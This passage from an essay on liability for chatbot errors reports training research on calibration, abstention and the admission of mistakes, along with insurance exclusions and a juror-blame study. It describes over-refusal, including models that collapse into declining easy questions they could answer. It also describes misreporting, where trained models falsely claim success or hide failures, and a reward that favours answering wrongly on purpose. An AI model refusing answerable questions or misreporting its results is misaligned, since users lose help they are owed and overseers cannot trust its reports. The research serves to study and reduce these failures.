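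A full calibration rule discourages needless hedging because it also penalises too little confidence. If a chatbot says it is 50% sure of answers that are right 95% of the time, its average Brier penalty is 0.25, compared with about 0.05 if it states 95%. A rule that holds companies liable only for overconfidence does not discourage needless hedging. Private lawsuits are unlikely to do so either, because few people could prove that they lost money through an unnecessary "I'm not sure". A regulator could discourage it by requiring that a chatbot's hedged answers be wrong much more often than its unhedged ones. If both were wrong 5% of the time, the company would fail the test, because the hedges would not help users tell which answers to doubt.

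### Training for stated confidence

Developers can build these incentives into reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The table shows the scoring that each legal rule would favour and how that scoring would most likely go wrong.

| Legal rule | Scoring it favours | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| No special liability | Points for right answers, no penalty for wrong ones | Guessing |
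| Strict liability | A penalty for wrong answers in proportion to damages | Refusing useful questions |
| Reasonable care | Whatever passes the tests that courts accept | Stopping at the accepted standard |
| Calibration | Points for right answers and for accurate confidence | Hedging everything, if only overconfidence counts |
| Public duty of truthfulness | A penalty for errors of the kind the regulator samples | Improving only what the regulator checks |

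Scoring for calibration has to reward right answers as well as accurate confidence. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model that has a 30% chance of being right and says so receives an average penalty of 0.21. It could reduce this to zero by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the penalty rewards becoming less accurate whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. A regulator that fined companies only for miscalibration would create the same incentive, although companies would still want right answers because customers pay for them.

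In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by giving one point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier penalty. If the model states its real chance of being right, p, its average score is p − p(1 − p), or p². This rises with p, so the model scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that likelihood accurately.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small openly available model, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from different paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed. For each question, the model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence level. The researchers compared it with a copy trained only to answer correctly.

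| | Right answers, same kind of question | Calibration error | Right answers, six other question sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Rewarded for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

On the kind of question it had practised, the model became almost perfectly calibrated and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The improvement carried over only partly to the other question sets, which covered trivia, common sense, science and mathematics. The average calibration gap on those sets was still 21 points. Ordinary training, by contrast, made calibration on new subjects worse than before. These results are another reason for a regulator to test drug doses separately.

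When Damani and colleagues told the copy trained only for right answers to think about its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 37 points to 34. This matters for dividing responsibility between the pharmacy and the developer, because the pharmacy can write instructions for the chatbot but may need the developer to retrain the model before the chatbot's stated confidence is reasonably reliable.

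### Rewards for abstaining

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the kind of scoring that strict liability would favour in *TruthRL*. Their model gained a point for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer, and they varied the score for abstaining, r. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability p of being right is above (1 + r)/2, so changing r has much the same effect as changing damages. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, answering questions using retrieved documents.

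| Score for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1, the same as a wrong answer | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the score for abstaining from −1 to 0 prevented about five wrong answers for every right answer lost. Raising it again to 0.5 reduced right answers by 6.1 percentage points and wrong answers by only 3.6. That tradeoff would still be worthwhile for questions about drug doses, where an error can do far more harm than a right answer does good, but not for film trivia.

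With the score at 0, the gains carried over to three question sets that the model had not trained on, where wrong answers fell by 26 to 57 percentage points and right answers increased. The model also did slightly better on school mathematics. Without retrieved documents, wrong answers still fell by more than half, but right answers fell too, from 32.1% to 31.0% on average for Llama and from 22.7% to 18.6% for a Qwen model. Nearly all these tests used short factual questions, so they give little idea of how the training would affect a long answer that mentions an electrician's past.

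The same scoring rule can affect two models very differently. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. When abstaining earned 0.3 points, the weaker model declined every question. The stronger one declined 41%, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell from 67.5% to 48.0%. The test had only about 100 questions, but the contrast is roughly what the liability model predicts. Answering scores better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 65%, and the weaker model was right less than half the time before this training. High damages would thus favour companies with the most accurate models and could drive weaker competitors out of medicine.

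Training can also make a model refuse questions that it should answer even under the developer's own scoring. Che and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a model learns only from the answers it tries. If it gets most of the training questions wrong, the penalties make it less likely to answer any question, even an easy one. Once it almost never answers, it almost never gets the chance to learn that answering an easy question earns a point. Developers usually also train a model to stay close to its original behaviour, but this constraint weakens at the same time. The developer may not notice the problem, because the average score rises from below zero towards zero as the model stops answering.

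In an experiment with a very small model, the median probability that it would answer, measured across 500 easy questions, fell from 100% to less than 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. A larger model also stopped answering, and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps. *KARL* (2026) reports a similar collapse with one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining and minus one for a wrong answer, the same scores that worked well in *TruthRL*. The mix of training questions probably explains much of the difference in results. Che and colleagues deliberately chose a mix on which answering everything would lose points.

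Their solution makes the model answer every question during training and give a confidence level, and it rewards both accuracy and calibration. The finished product withholds any answer below a chosen confidence. The very small model went from answering 47% of questions to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers read its confidence from its internal state, so they have not shown that the method works when a model puts its confidence into words. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) instead gives a smaller reward for abstaining on questions that the model can probably answer.

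If training for calibration avoids most over-refusal, a developer facing strict liability also has good reason to use it. The developer can train one model to estimate its chance of being right, then require high confidence for answers about drug doses and less for answers about opening hours. A company whose model refuses all medical questions could not then easily blame the law, since it could have withheld only the doubtful answers.

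### Training models to admit mistakes

A chatbot can still prevent harm by correcting a mistake in time. If the pharmacy's chatbot had corrected the dose a minute later, the woman might not have taken it. The chatbot in the Hangzhou case instead insisted that its false information about a campus was right.

Scoring only the final answer leaves it largely to chance whether a model admits failure. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles. The model had already learned to report failures, but the training rewarded only correct solutions. The 20 versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. When they didn't admit a failure, they either ended without mentioning it or falsely claimed success.

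The researchers restarted one training run ten times from the same halfway point, changing only the random choices that followed, and the share of admitted failures ranged from 11% to 88%. They reduced the variation by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour when it failed. The penalty made the small model somewhat worse at the puzzles, while a larger one improved slightly.

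An audit of one version is therefore weak evidence of whether the next will admit its mistakes, even if the two are equally accurate. A regulator that wants honest corrections has to test for them after each retraining. However, the effects of training a model to admit mistakes may carry over fairly broadly. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) found in *Spilling the Beans* that training a model to admit factual errors also made it more honest in very different situations.

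The law could discourage such training if courts treated a chatbot's correction as proof that the company had been careless, because the developer would then be better off with a model that didn't correct its mistakes. Many US states keep a doctor's expressions of sympathy out of evidence for a similar reason, although fewer protect an admission of fault. A court could accept a correction as evidence that the first answer was false, which the woman has to prove anyway, but not as evidence of negligence. It could also reduce damages when a prompt correction limits the harm.

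### How companies and insurers respond to legal risk

In late 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, an openly available Google model, had generated a false allegation of sexual misconduct against her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, and said it had never meant consumers to use the model for factual questions. Developers could still use it through Google's programming interface, and anyone with a downloaded copy could keep using it.

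The removal cost Google little and did not make the model more accurate. This fits the prediction that a company will withdraw an answer that earns it almost nothing once that answer becomes risky. But Google's response to one complaint from a powerful politician is weak evidence of how companies would respond to ordinary claims for damages.

Insurers are also trying to limit their exposure. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard insurance wording, introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for businesses' general liability policies. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that normally includes defamation. Another removes cover for only that last category, and the third removes it for bodily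 injury and property damage caused by a company's products or completed work.

If the pharmacy's policy contained the broadest exclusion, the insurer would not pay the woman's claim. The narrower exclusion for personal and advertising injury would leave her claim covered but would still exclude one like the electrician's. The wording applies to any machine-learning system that can create "content or responses", not just chatbots, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents.

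The insurer Berkley has gone further with what it calls an absolute AI exclusion, for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of employee benefits. The exclusion applies even to a policyholder's failure to recognise AI content that someone else produced. The law firm Fasken's *Insurers Could Pull Back From AI Coverage* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that several major insurers had asked US regulators to approve broad exclusions.

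These exclusions weaken the argument that strict liability works because companies can insure against errors. A large developer can pay claims from its own funds, but a small pharmacy chain might have to remove its chatbot. A company with no insurance and few assets may keep its chatbot running because it can't lose more than it owns, and its victims may go unpaid.

It is too early to say that insurance will disappear. In July 2026 nobody knew how many insurers were using Verisk's exclusions, and a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal expected that some insurers might cover the risk for a higher premium. Most AI lawsuits so far have concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, so the exclusions do not reflect concern about false answers alone. Insurers could price the risk of false answers more easily if companies gave them audited error rates for particular subjects.

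### Where jurors put the blame

The amount a company expects to pay also depends on how jurors divide the fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to read short descriptions of accidents involving generative AI and judge them as jurors. Each person judged two of four cases, about a fake kidnapping, a harmful diet plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

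About 36% of participants had blamed the AI in at least one case. One of them assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When the participant reassigned the fault without the AI, the company's share fell to 30%, while the victim's rose to 25% and the user's to 45%. If the company had taken on the AI's share, the company's would have risen to 55%.

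In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, at least some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user instead of the company. That figure includes people who scaled up the other three shares in proportion. In 27% of the judgments, the victim or user received more than a proportional share and the company received less. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the company should answer for everything its AI does. The participants also read only brief descriptions, without hearing lawyers or discussing the case with other jurors.

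If real juries behave this way, companies will pay for only part of the harm they cause, and they will profit from giving riskier answers. In most US states, raising a victim's share of the fault from 10% to 25% would reduce the compensation from 90% to 75% of the loss. In the few states that still bar claims by victims who are even slightly at fault, the victim would normally get nothing either way.

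Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for companies and users who are careless with generative AI. A victim could then collect the full compensation from either, whatever their shares of the fault. The experiment found little sign of one risk of this rule, that juries might invent some fault for a rich company to make it pay. When participants learned of rules that make compensation jump at a certain share of fault, they moved a share across that point in only 10 of 258 judgments.

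If a jury blamed both a careless company and a homeowner who should have checked the accusation, joint and several liability would let the electrician recover his full damages from the company. It would not help the woman, because she was both the user and the victim, and any blame that jurors moved from the AI to its user would reduce her compensation.
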